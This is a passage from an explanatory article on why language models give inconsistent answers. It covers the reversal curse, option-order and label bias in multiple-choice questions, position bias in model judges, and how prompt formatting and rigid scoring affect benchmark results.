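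Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order, learn in nearly the same way. But it isn't obvious why this should cure the reversal curse. Hiding "Ann" in "Ann's husband is Bob" trains the model to predict Ann when Bob is to the right of the blank. In the question "Bob's wife is ___", Bob is to the left. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how learning could carry over from one arrangement to the other. In their one-layer model, Bob's contribution to Ann's score is

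α × Y(Ann, Bob)

Y is a table like W, and Y(Ann, Bob) is Ann's score in Bob's column. The other factor, α, is the attention weight from the blank to Bob. In most modern language models, a token's position affects only the attention, so both arrangements use the same entry in Y. Jeon and colleagues prove that training with "Ann" hidden raises this entry.

Training in one direction helps the model answer the question about Bob's wife only if the blank also attends to Bob when he is on the left. Jeon and colleagues show that the attention scores for the two arrangements should be positively correlated. Their proof for RoPE, the most common method of encoding position, relies on a statistical assumption that may not hold in real models. The theory predicts a perfect correlation for ALiBi, another method, and a weaker benefit when position also affects the stored content. Their experiments on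 ten-token sequences matched that order. After training in one direction, accuracy in the other was 99.8% with ALiBi, 43.1% with RoPE and 11.5% when position affected the content. A next-token model scored 0%.

The proofs cover only models with one layer, but LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model from 2025, behaved as they predict. Fine-tuning it in one direction also raised the probability of the right answer in the other direction, though that probability remained lower. The theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", or what stops it from reversing sentences that it shouldn't.

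The reversal curse depends on the training text and objective as well as the architecture. Golovneva and colleagues removed much of the failure by changing only the text, and Lv and colleagues removed much of it by changing the objective and the attention that goes with it. The failure occurs only when the text presents a fact in one order and the objective trains prediction in one direction. It doesn't always occur even then, since Wang and Sun's transformers could reverse facts about entities represented by a single token. The architecture also matters, as the experiments with different position encodings show, but mostly because it determines how far learning in one direction carries over to the other.

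By the retraining test, the failure comes from how developers build and train the models, because it largely goes away when they change the objective but keep the text the same. Human writing still influences which facts the failure affects, since writers usually mention a celebrity before the celebrity's parent.

### One stored fact or two?

A model that answers correctly in both directions may have learned that two sentences express the same fact, or it may have learned two separate associations. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which happens when masked training repairs the reversal curse.

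The researchers used two forms of masked training. BERT-style models, which use the text on both sides of a blank, learned to fill it in. Decoder-only models, which read from left to right like most current language models, received a sentence with blanks followed by the complete sentence, and learned to predict the complete one. If the blank was a celebrity's name, the model had to produce the name with the description already in its input. The tests with real words and invented names used BERT-Large (2018) and the decoder-only Gemma 3 4B (2025). For the simplest test, with artificial symbols, the researchers trained small models from scratch.

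In all these tests, the training data gave some facts in both directions and others in only one. The table shows the models' accuracy on the one-direction facts when tested in the missing direction. With ordinary next-token prediction, accuracy was near 0%.

| Test material | BERT-style | Decoder-only with masking | Either, with the source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
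| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

BERT-Large and Gemma differ in size, architecture and earlier training, so the gap between 86.4% and 45.0% doesn't show that BERT-style training is better. The last column is more informative. For those results, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid other parts of each training sentence but never the source, which is the entity that comes first and is the answer to the reverse question. Accuracy fell to zero on all three kinds of material. Attending in both directions didn't help a model that wasn't trained to predict the source from the rest of the sentence.

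Another of their experiments supports the same point without any reversal. They trained a BERT-style model on sentences of the form "A, then B", hiding A and the relation but never B. When they hid B and asked the model to predict it, with the sentence still in its original order, accuracy was 0%. The four-name table would fail in the same way, because training only to predict Ann from Bob fills in Bob's column, while a question about Ann uses Ann's column.

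The repaired models had learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they did not complete "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp". They supplied "femp" only where it made the sentence true. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that one could call this real generalisation if judging by behaviour.

To see how the models stored facts, the researchers recorded each model's layer activations at the point where it supplies the missing entity. They did this for 20 facts in both directions and measured the cosine distance between the two activation patterns. The patterns were far apart, although one might expect them to be close if a model had a single representation of each fact. In the BERT-style model, the reverse of a fact was about as distant as an unrelated fact.

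This is fairly weak evidence for separate storage. At the point of measurement, the network is about to produce Bob in one case and Ann in the other, so the patterns would probably differ even if both answers came from the same stored fact.

The next test by Coda-Forno and colleagues deals with part of this objection. Even if two patterns are far apart, the same step might always lead from a fact to its reverse. From each fact's pattern, they subtracted the pattern for its reverse and, separately, the pattern for another fact. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. If reversal were a standard step, the differences between facts and their reverses should have something recognisable in common. In the decoder-only model, the probe did no better than chance. In the BERT-style model, it failed mainly when the other fact had the same source.

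Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. They limit the claim to linear structure, because a nonlinear operation could connect a fact to its reverse without the probe detecting it. The probe could even miss some linear operations, such as a rotation, which moves different patterns in different directions, so the differences need not resemble one another. The paper is also inconsistent about which form of training groups facts more strongly by their source. Its distance results point to the decoder-only model, but its conclusion points to the BERT-style one. Separate entries are a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the experiments with hidden sources are much stronger evidence than the measurements inside the network.

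A behavioural test might show more clearly whether a repaired model stores a fact once or twice. If it stores the fact once, changing it in one direction should change it in the other. Wang and Sun cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, which found that editing a fact in a model's weights does not update the reverse direction. That study did not test the repairs described here, but if a repaired model does store the fact twice, an edit could make it contradict itself. Suppose the model has learned both that Ann's husband is Bob and that Bob's wife is Ann, and someone then edits it to say that Ann's husband is Dan. It might still answer that Bob's wife is Ann. In this respect the repaired model would be worse than an unrepaired one, which would have failed to name Bob's wife.

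## Why does the order of the options change a model's answer?

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change the question or the right answer, so a consistent model should choose the same option wherever it appears. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers asked it which type of energy a radiator gives off, rotating the four options so that each appeared once as A. The model answered A every time, so it chose heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. Only one of these can be right, so this is an inconsistency in the strict sense, unlike a failure to recall a fact backwards.

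### How often current models change their answers

A model may also change its answer when asked the same question again with the options in the same order, so a good test has to separate the effect of order from noise. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,700 graduate-level and legal exam questions to six general-purpose models set to low-effort reasoning. They asked each question eight times with the options in their original order and also in eight different presentations. With the order fixed, GPT-6.1-sol gave more than one answer to 18% of the questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 17%. Reordering raised this share by 2 to 7 points, depending on the model, so most of the inconsistency would have occurred without it.

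Accuracy is a poor measure of how many answers change when the options are reordered. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed 170 answers, but its score rose by six questions. It went from right to wrong on 56 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong answer to another on 52.

On easier questions, the strongest models show almost no effect of order. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to reply with a single letter to questions from MMLU, a standard test of general and academic knowledge. GPT-6.1-sol changed 1.7% of its answers when asked again with the options in the same order and 1.6% when the options were in a different order. GPT-6-luna, the only one of the three with a clear effect of order, changed 16.8% with the same order and 21.0% with a different one.

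The effect is much larger in some models that answer without reasoning. Song and colleagues focused on models that assign a probability to each option directly instead of generating text. When the order of the options varied, one of these models, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, went wrong at least once on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Noise cannot explain these errors, because the model never changed an answer while the order stayed fixed.

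In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning reduces position bias. They placed every correct answer at A, then every correct answer at B, and so on. When DeepSeek-V4 answered MMLU questions directly, its accuracy varied by 8.1 points across placements. Prompting it to think step by step reduced the variation to 1.5 points. Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are nearly immune to the bias. Their results were less reassuring in other languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points even with step-by-step prompting.

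Older models were more sensitive to the order of the options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to look for the orders that most helped and most hurt the model on each question. On logical deduction, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 84.2% in the worst orders and 97.3% in the best. On abstract algebra, its score ranged from 27% to 80%. InstructGPT's score on logical deduction ranged from 25% to 99%.

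These gaps are between the best and worst orders, so they don't measure the effect of an ordinary reshuffle. Given enough orders to choose from, a model that guessed at random would also score close to 0% in the worst orders and close to 100% in the best.

### How a small preference decides the answer

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. When X is labelled A and Y is labelled B, the model gives A a probability of 55%. When the options are swapped, so that Y is labelled A, it gives A 60%. The model picks A both times, but the higher probability when Y is labelled A shows that it prefers Y to X.

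The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%. Let *a* be the advantage an option gets from being A, and *c* the advantage of X over Y on content. If the two simply add up, then

*a* + *c* = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

*a* − *c* = ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41

Solving these gives *a* ≈ 0.30 and *c* ≈ −0.10. The model slightly prefers Y and would give it about 53% if being option A gave no advantage.

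An advantage of 0.30 can change the choice only when the model is close to undecided, with a content preference between about 43% and 57%. If the model preferred X at 95%, the same advantage would raise that to 96% when X was option A and lower it to 93% when X was option B, so the model would still choose X in either order.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured in 2023 that order matters when a model is uncertain among its top two or three choices. When they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions on which order mattered. This is weak support without the corresponding figure for questions on which order didn't matter.

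Ok and colleagues provide better evidence from 41 open models and 12 sets of questions. The share of answers that changed with order fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). They also measured the gap in probability between the two most probable options in the original order. When they compared a question whose answer changed with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so the gap doesn't just reflect accuracy. They leave open whether uncertainty causes the changes.

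If this account is right, bias should be hard to detect when the questions are easy for the model. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that supports this prediction. In the four commercial models tested, position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

### Label or position?

In the example, a model might favor option A because of its label, its place at the top of the list, or both. Label bias is a preference for a particular letter, regardless of the option's content or position, while position bias is a preference for a particular place in the list, regardless of the label.

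One way to separate the effect of the label from the effect of position is to print the labels in reverse, so that the first option is B and the second is A. Suppose the advantage of the option labelled A then falls from 0.30 to 0.10. If *l* is the effect of being labelled A and *p* the effect of coming first, then *l* + *p* = 0.30 and *l* − *p* = 0.10, so *l* is 0.20 and *p* is 0.10.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used a similar approach on 20 models. They first showed how large the combined effect could be. Llama-30B (2023) scored 68.2% on MMLU when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when they were all at D.

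They then shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Any label could now appear in any position, so a preference for one position would no longer favour a particular label. To measure bias, they calculated how often the model found the correct answer under each label and took the standard deviation of these rates. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the usual labels and 5.1 with shuffled ones. It dropped to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, which left only position bias. They concluded that label bias was the main cause.

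That conclusion fits GPT-3.5 better than some of the other models. Without labels, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias, and Llama-2-70B's bias grew slightly on two of the three question sets. Removing the labels also changes the task, because the model has to produce or score a whole option instead of a letter.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling experiment and found that the results varied too much between models to rule out position bias. It also replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still favoured some symbols over others, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably.

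Song and colleagues provide clearer evidence that position has an effect. Each option kept its label when it moved, so any advantage from the label moved with it and cannot explain why AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 changed its answers. Position bias and label bias both exist, and their relative size depends on the model.

### Where the biases come from

"Embers of Autoregression" argues that a model tends to give the more common output when the input leaves the answer uncertain, and label bias fits this argument. A model that answers with a letter is predicting the next token, and some letters may be more likely than others after the word "Answer", whatever the question.

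Zheng and colleagues found that Llama models of different sizes favoured different letters despite learning from the same data. So the preference can't be explained only by how often each letter is the correct answer in the training text. The researchers suspect that this frequency interacts with the model's size and training settings.

The letter preference influences the answers, whatever its source. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference from 5% of the questions. On the remaining questions, answers that changed with the order of the options tended to land on the preferred letters. Correcting for the estimated preference reduced this tendency, while correcting for a scrambled version, with the preferences assigned to the wrong letters, increased it.

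Left-to-right attention is a likely source of position bias. A standard transformer processes each option with access to the options before it but not those after it, so swapping two options changes how the network represents each one. This explains how order can affect the answer, but not why a model favours one end of the list.

The favoured position also depends on the task. In 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, models generally did best on multiple-choice questions when the correct answer came first. When the answer was in one of 20 documents, most did best if that document was near the beginning or the end. None of these experiments changed the attention while keeping the training text the same, as the retraining test requires, so they don't settle the cause. Even a nonhuman cause would not rule out a human analogue, since survey respondents are sensitive to order too.

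### Correcting for order

The simplest remedy is to ask the question in several orders and average the probabilities each option receives. In the example, X gets 55% as A and 40% as B, which averages 47.5%, so the corrected choice is Y. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but researchers often use only the four rotations, which put each option under each label once. This still requires running the model four times per question instead of once.

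Averaging can also improve accuracy. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka took a majority vote over ten random orders, which raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 1 to 8 points and GPT-4's by at most 2.

Zheng and colleagues developed a cheaper method, PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each label and removes it. It asks a small sample of questions, such as 5%, in all four rotations and averages the logarithm of each label's probability. Every label holds every option once, so the content averages out and the label's own advantage remains. For the other questions, PriDe asks once and divides:

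corrected probability of an option ∝ observed probability of its label / estimated preference for that label

With two options, this amounts to subtracting *a* from the log-odds. Suppose the model gives A 52% on a new question, which is 0.08 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.30 leaves −0.22, so the corrected answer is B, at about 56%. With four options and a 5% sample, the method needs about 15% more queries instead of 300% more. Its estimate of the preference for a label includes any preference for the label's usual position, so it corrects for both without distinguishing them.

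PriDe assumes that the preference is much the same from one question to the next, and it needs the probabilities of individual tokens. *GYROval* (2026) points out that commercial providers rarely supply these probabilities, which leaves reordering as the only practical remedy for many models. Zheng and colleagues estimated them for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers, which is expensive.

Ok and colleagues compared what the two kinds of remedy achieve. They started from the fact that if a model sticks to the same option through all four rotations, that question contributes one answer to each letter. Only questions whose answer changes can make the letters uneven. It follows that

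unevenness over all questions = share of questions that change × unevenness among those questions

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers. For example, suppose 20% of questions change, and on these A gets 55% of the answers and the other letters 15% each. Over all questions, A then gets 31% and the others 23% each.

Removing the letter preference with PriDe spread the changing answers more evenly across the letters, but about as many questions changed answers as before. Combining the probabilities from each order and its reverse mainly reduced the number of questions that changed, by about a third. Before either correction, moving all the correct answers from one letter to another shifted accuracy by up to 16.7 points on average. PriDe reduced this shift to 9.6 points, combining each order with its reverse reduced it to 8.2, and using both reduced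 it to 5.3.

Reversing the options swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a steady preference for earlier options but not a preference for the outer options over the inner ones. Combining the two orders stopped some answers from changing, but about two in five of those answers were wrong.

A model may choose the right option consistently for a bad reason. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the options from legal questions without the questions. The models could recognise some correct options from their content alone, and reordering the options did not prevent this.

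### When the model is the judge

When a model judges which of two answers is better, its preference for a position can decide the winner. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tampered ML* with 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a methodological flaw added, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The model had to pick the sounder proposal in each pair, once in each order.

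Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order was scored separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. This implies that it chose the option in the same position both times, contradicting itself, on about 46% of pairs. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs.

The test makes these judges look less consistent than they would be in general, for two reasons. Ebadian and colleagues left out pairs that some models had judged correctly in both orders, and they mostly asked for only one judgment per order, so some reversals are noise. But if all the reversals were noise, models that were right in only one order would be right about equally often in each. Instead, they were usually right when the sound proposal came first.

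These judges reasoned before deciding, so the near-immunity that Li and colleagues report for reasoning models on MMLU does not extend to close comparisons. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so the judges had not simply missed the flaws. In one example, a model praised a proposal for excluding certain failures when that proposal came first, but called the same exclusion a red flag when the proposal came second.

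Models used as judges differ in which slot they favour. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 leaned towards the first answer, whereas *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong preference for the second. Swapping the answers affected Haiku's verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of these and the first slot both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference.

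*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one slot about 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split. A judge with an even split can still be inconsistent, because it might favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

The usual remedy is to ask for a verdict in both orders and average the results. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that this removes the preference for a slot but makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Suppose the better answer has an advantage of 1 in log-odds and the favoured slot an advantage of 2. The better answer then wins 95% of the time in the favoured slot and 27% in the other, an average of 61%. Without the slot preference, it would win 73% of the time. Estimating the slot preference separately avoids this distortion.

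Another option is to score each answer alone, which rules out order effects. Ebadian and colleagues had models rate proposals one at a time from 0 to 100, then checked whether the sound proposal in each pair got the higher score. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse than when it compared the two directly.

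## How much does prompt format matter, and how much is scoring error?

Prompt format means features such as spacing, punctuation and labels that can change without changing the prompt's meaning. Suppose a model's answer to a question is marked right when the prompt ends in "Answer:" and wrong when it ends in "ANSWER:". The model may have changed its answer, which is as inconsistent as changing its choice when the answer options are reordered. Or it may have given the same answer in different forms, and the scoring software may have recognised only one of them.

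### Separators, spacing and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar for prompt formats. A prompt in this grammar consists of fields, each with a name, a separator and some text, such as "Passage:" followed by the passage. The grammar can vary the separator, the spacing, the capitalisation of field names and the style of list numbering, such as (A), [I] or 1, without changing the words.

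"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested models on randomly chosen formats and reports the spread, or the difference between a model's accuracy in its best and worst formats. The tests used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. Over ten formats, the median spread was 7.5 points. The headline figure is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B (2023), but the largest spread in the paper is 87.6 points, for LLaMA-2-70B on one task over 320 formats. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2, also over 320 formats. Adding formats can widen a spread but can't narrow it, so the figures for 320 formats are not comparable with those for ten.

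Some tiny formatting changes affected accuracy. On one task, removing the space after each separator raised accuracy from 41.8% to 61.6%. On another, writing the field names in lower case instead of capitals raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%. No format was good in general. When one format beat another on one model, it did so on a second model only 56–61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are dated. The paper also contains an early sign that scoring was part of the problem. Its main results count a model as right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other valid answers. When Sclar and colleagues instead required the generated text to begin with the correct answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Models that scored badly in a format had often not given any of the valid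 answers.

Which format was better could depend on the scoring method. In one task, the model identifies the type of stereotype in a passage. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when responses were scored by ranking probabilities, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when they were scored by matching the generated text.

### Scoring by rule and scoring by judge

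In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the reported sensitivity to format comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels (letters or numbers), and the way they asked for the answer. In one, the model had to write "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, while another ended with "Response:".

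They scored the answers in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions. For questions about a story, it counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" would get only half credit if the reference was "50 years". In the other method, they gave another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked it whether the response matched the reference.

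The difference was largest for Gemma-2 (2024) on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points and average accuracy was 90%. Gemma-2 could evidently answer most of the questions whatever the template.

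Comparing the probabilities of the answer options can fail because it looks only at the token directly after the prompt. If a model is about to write "I have chosen option B", both "A" and "B" are very unlikely to be its next token, and which of them is more likely may have little to do with the answer the model would have given. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template typically influences a model's next-token scores more than the question does.

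Rule-based scoring can work well if it accepts different ways of writing the same answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as with the judge. Rigid scoring also increased the variation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023), which had a standard deviation of 14.1 points with rigid scoring and 1.8 with the judge. This suggests that scoring also inflated some of the spreads that Sclar and colleagues found in the same family of models, although the two studies used different formats.

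A single bad template can greatly increase the measured effect of prompt wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested three models on MMLU. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were so long that they were cut off. Messing excluded this wording, but including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

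Judge models also make errors. Messing found that differences between three judge models accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark without an answer key. This is less of a problem for Hua and colleagues, whose judge only had to compare a response with a reference answer. A second judge gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge.

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark answers by hand. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness.

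But on the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model was right. Scoring error can explain little of this, although the students had to mark ambiguous answers as wrong, so they may have counted some poorly expressed answers as changes. Sampling noise should also be small, because the models always picked the most likely token. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share of questions with such a change was 48%.

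As with reordered options, average accuracy can be stable while individual answers change. The average is what matters for measuring a model's ability, but inconsistency depends more on how many answers changed, which a standard deviation of 0.005 doesn't show.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* were all cleanly written, while real prompts often aren't. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a paper revised in October 2026, altered the questions in standard benchmarks in four ways:

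- *Word-level changes* introduce typos, delete common words such as "of", insert extra spaces, or merge and split words.
- *Padding* puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- *Added text* gives the model a persona, makes an emotional appeal or adds an explanatory paraphrase.
- *Paraphrases* reword the question, using GPT-4o.

Some of these changes are severe. The default setting for typos gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for errors. The setting for extra spacing gives each character a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten spaces.

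Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with typos or with deleted, merged or split words, and it found a problem in five. In one kind of failure, splitting the phrase "greater than" changed the logic of the question.

Experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 rarely found a problem, most disagreements were probably over questions that the experts considered damaged, so the true preservation rate may be somewhat below the reported 99.8%. A question can also keep its meaning but become harder to read, which might affect people too.

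Some other studies change more than the form of a prompt. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions. A judge model's scores for the quality of the answers varied between versions. But some versions added irrelevant background or vague terms such as "roughly", so a different answer was not necessarily inconsistent.

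### Splitting the variance

*Brittlebench* separates the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of all these numbers then has two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance between questions is high if a model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The variance within questions is high if the wording changes whether the model gets the same question right. If a model gets a question right in a share *p* of the wordings, the variance within that question is *p*(1 − *p*).

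Suppose a model answers three questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Right answers | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model is right 6 times out of 12, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column averages about 0.083, so wording accounts for a third of the variance, and differences between the questions account for the rest.

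By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (both 2025). Wording can account for half of the variance even when it changes few answers. Suppose a model gets 24 out of 25 questions right in every wording and the last one right in half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 98%, yet wording accounts for 51% of the variance because the total variance is so small.

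Romanou and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that the models are now similarly competent on these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in how robust they are to wording. This is plausible for MMLU. GPQA is much harder, and a better explanation there may be that models are often nearly undecided. A small effect of the format can then change the answer, just as a small preference for a label can.

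The wording share also includes sampling noise, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once. They set the temperature to zero for Claude Opus 4.5, which reduces the noise but may not remove it. They describe the wording share as an upper limit. The noise can be large at ordinary settings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when comparing two models, sampling different answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

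The hand-marked answers from Hua and colleagues allow a rough comparison with *Brittlebench*. Hua and colleagues report agreement between their 12 templates as Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 1 if the templates always agree and around 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. With 12 templates, the wording share is (11/12)(1 − κ), which comes to 17% for all the marked answers together and between 19% and 30% for the individual benchmarks. Subtracting these figures from *Brittlebench*'s wouldn't give the amount of scoring error, because the two studies used different models and changed the prompts differently. But the figures do show that wording still has an effect when people mark the answers.

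### How much accuracy falls

The table gives accuracy on the original questions and the number of points lost to each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
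| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the most harmful change of its type, so the typical drop is smaller. Inserting runs of spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points, typos by 4.3, splitting words by 1.9 and adding spaces around punctuation by 0.2. The paper's headline drop of about 21% is for Llama 3.1 8B with added quotation marks.

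GPT-5 was tested with reasoning set to the minimum, so its results are weak evidence of how it performs with normal reasoning. It scored lower than Qwen3-32B even on the original questions. It was also the only model in the table whose score fell by more than a point when the questions were paraphrased, and the size of the drop varied greatly between benchmarks.

Romanou and colleagues conclude that larger models also have the problem. That is true for word-level changes, but padding and added text hurt the smallest model in the table far more than the others. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that sensitivity decreased with size across 50 open models. They measured how a new prompt changes how much combinations of input words contribute to the model's output score, so accuracy could still fall by the same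 amount in large and small models.

Rigid scoring may explain part of the padding results. The software counted an answer only if the model put it inside a specified tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% with added quotation marks and 10.7% when the prompt also included worked examples. Guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options. The model probably omitted or misused the tag on many questions, so we can't tell from its score how many of its choices changed.

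In programming tasks, changes to the prompt's text can carry over into the answer. When words in the prompt were split, models also split the names in their code, so "number" became "numbe r" and the program no longer ran. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 37.2% to 0.9%. The scoring was correct because the code didn't work, but the models had often kept the intended logic.

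### What survives both studies

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Paraphrasing a prompt barely affects average accuracy in most models, provided the scoring recognises a correct answer. In *Brittlebench*, every model except GPT-5 lost less than 1.2 points on paraphrased prompts, and some open models did slightly better. Spreads of 50 points or more are therefore poor evidence that format changes the substance of a model's answers, unless someone has checked the answers themselves.

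The losses from typos and extra spaces are smaller but harder to attribute to scoring error. Hua and colleagues didn't test such changes, so their results can't account for these losses. Romanou and colleagues also analyzed Claude Opus 4.5 separately, leaving out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces still reduced its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. When the model reasoned step by step, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, so reasoning removed only a small part of the loss. Two or three points is a reasonable estimate of the loss for this model under fairly heavy noise, but not for the occasional typo, and newer models may do better.

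The evidence on rankings is weaker. Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models and includes cases where just two adjacent models swapped places. Line breaks and quotation marks changed the rankings most, and at least the quotation marks probably caused scoring errors.

Still, the rankings of models with similar scores can depend on the template even when a judge marks the answers. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings of four open models under different templates. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

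Averaging over several wordings makes a benchmark score more reliable. Messing found that once a test on MMLU has used all the available questions, adding wordings could cut the remaining error in the score by about half. Averaging doesn't make the model more consistent, so someone who asks a question once still gets an answer that may depend on their wording.

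## Do people react to the same changes of order and wording?

People also change their answers when a survey lists the options in a different order. In written questionnaires they favour options near the top of the list, but when an interviewer reads the options aloud they favour those near the end. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, trace this finding to Krosnick and Alwin (1987). The usual explanation is that respondents often settle for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. A reader may stop at the first acceptable option, while a listener may remember the last options best. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, describe the effects in people as generally modest.

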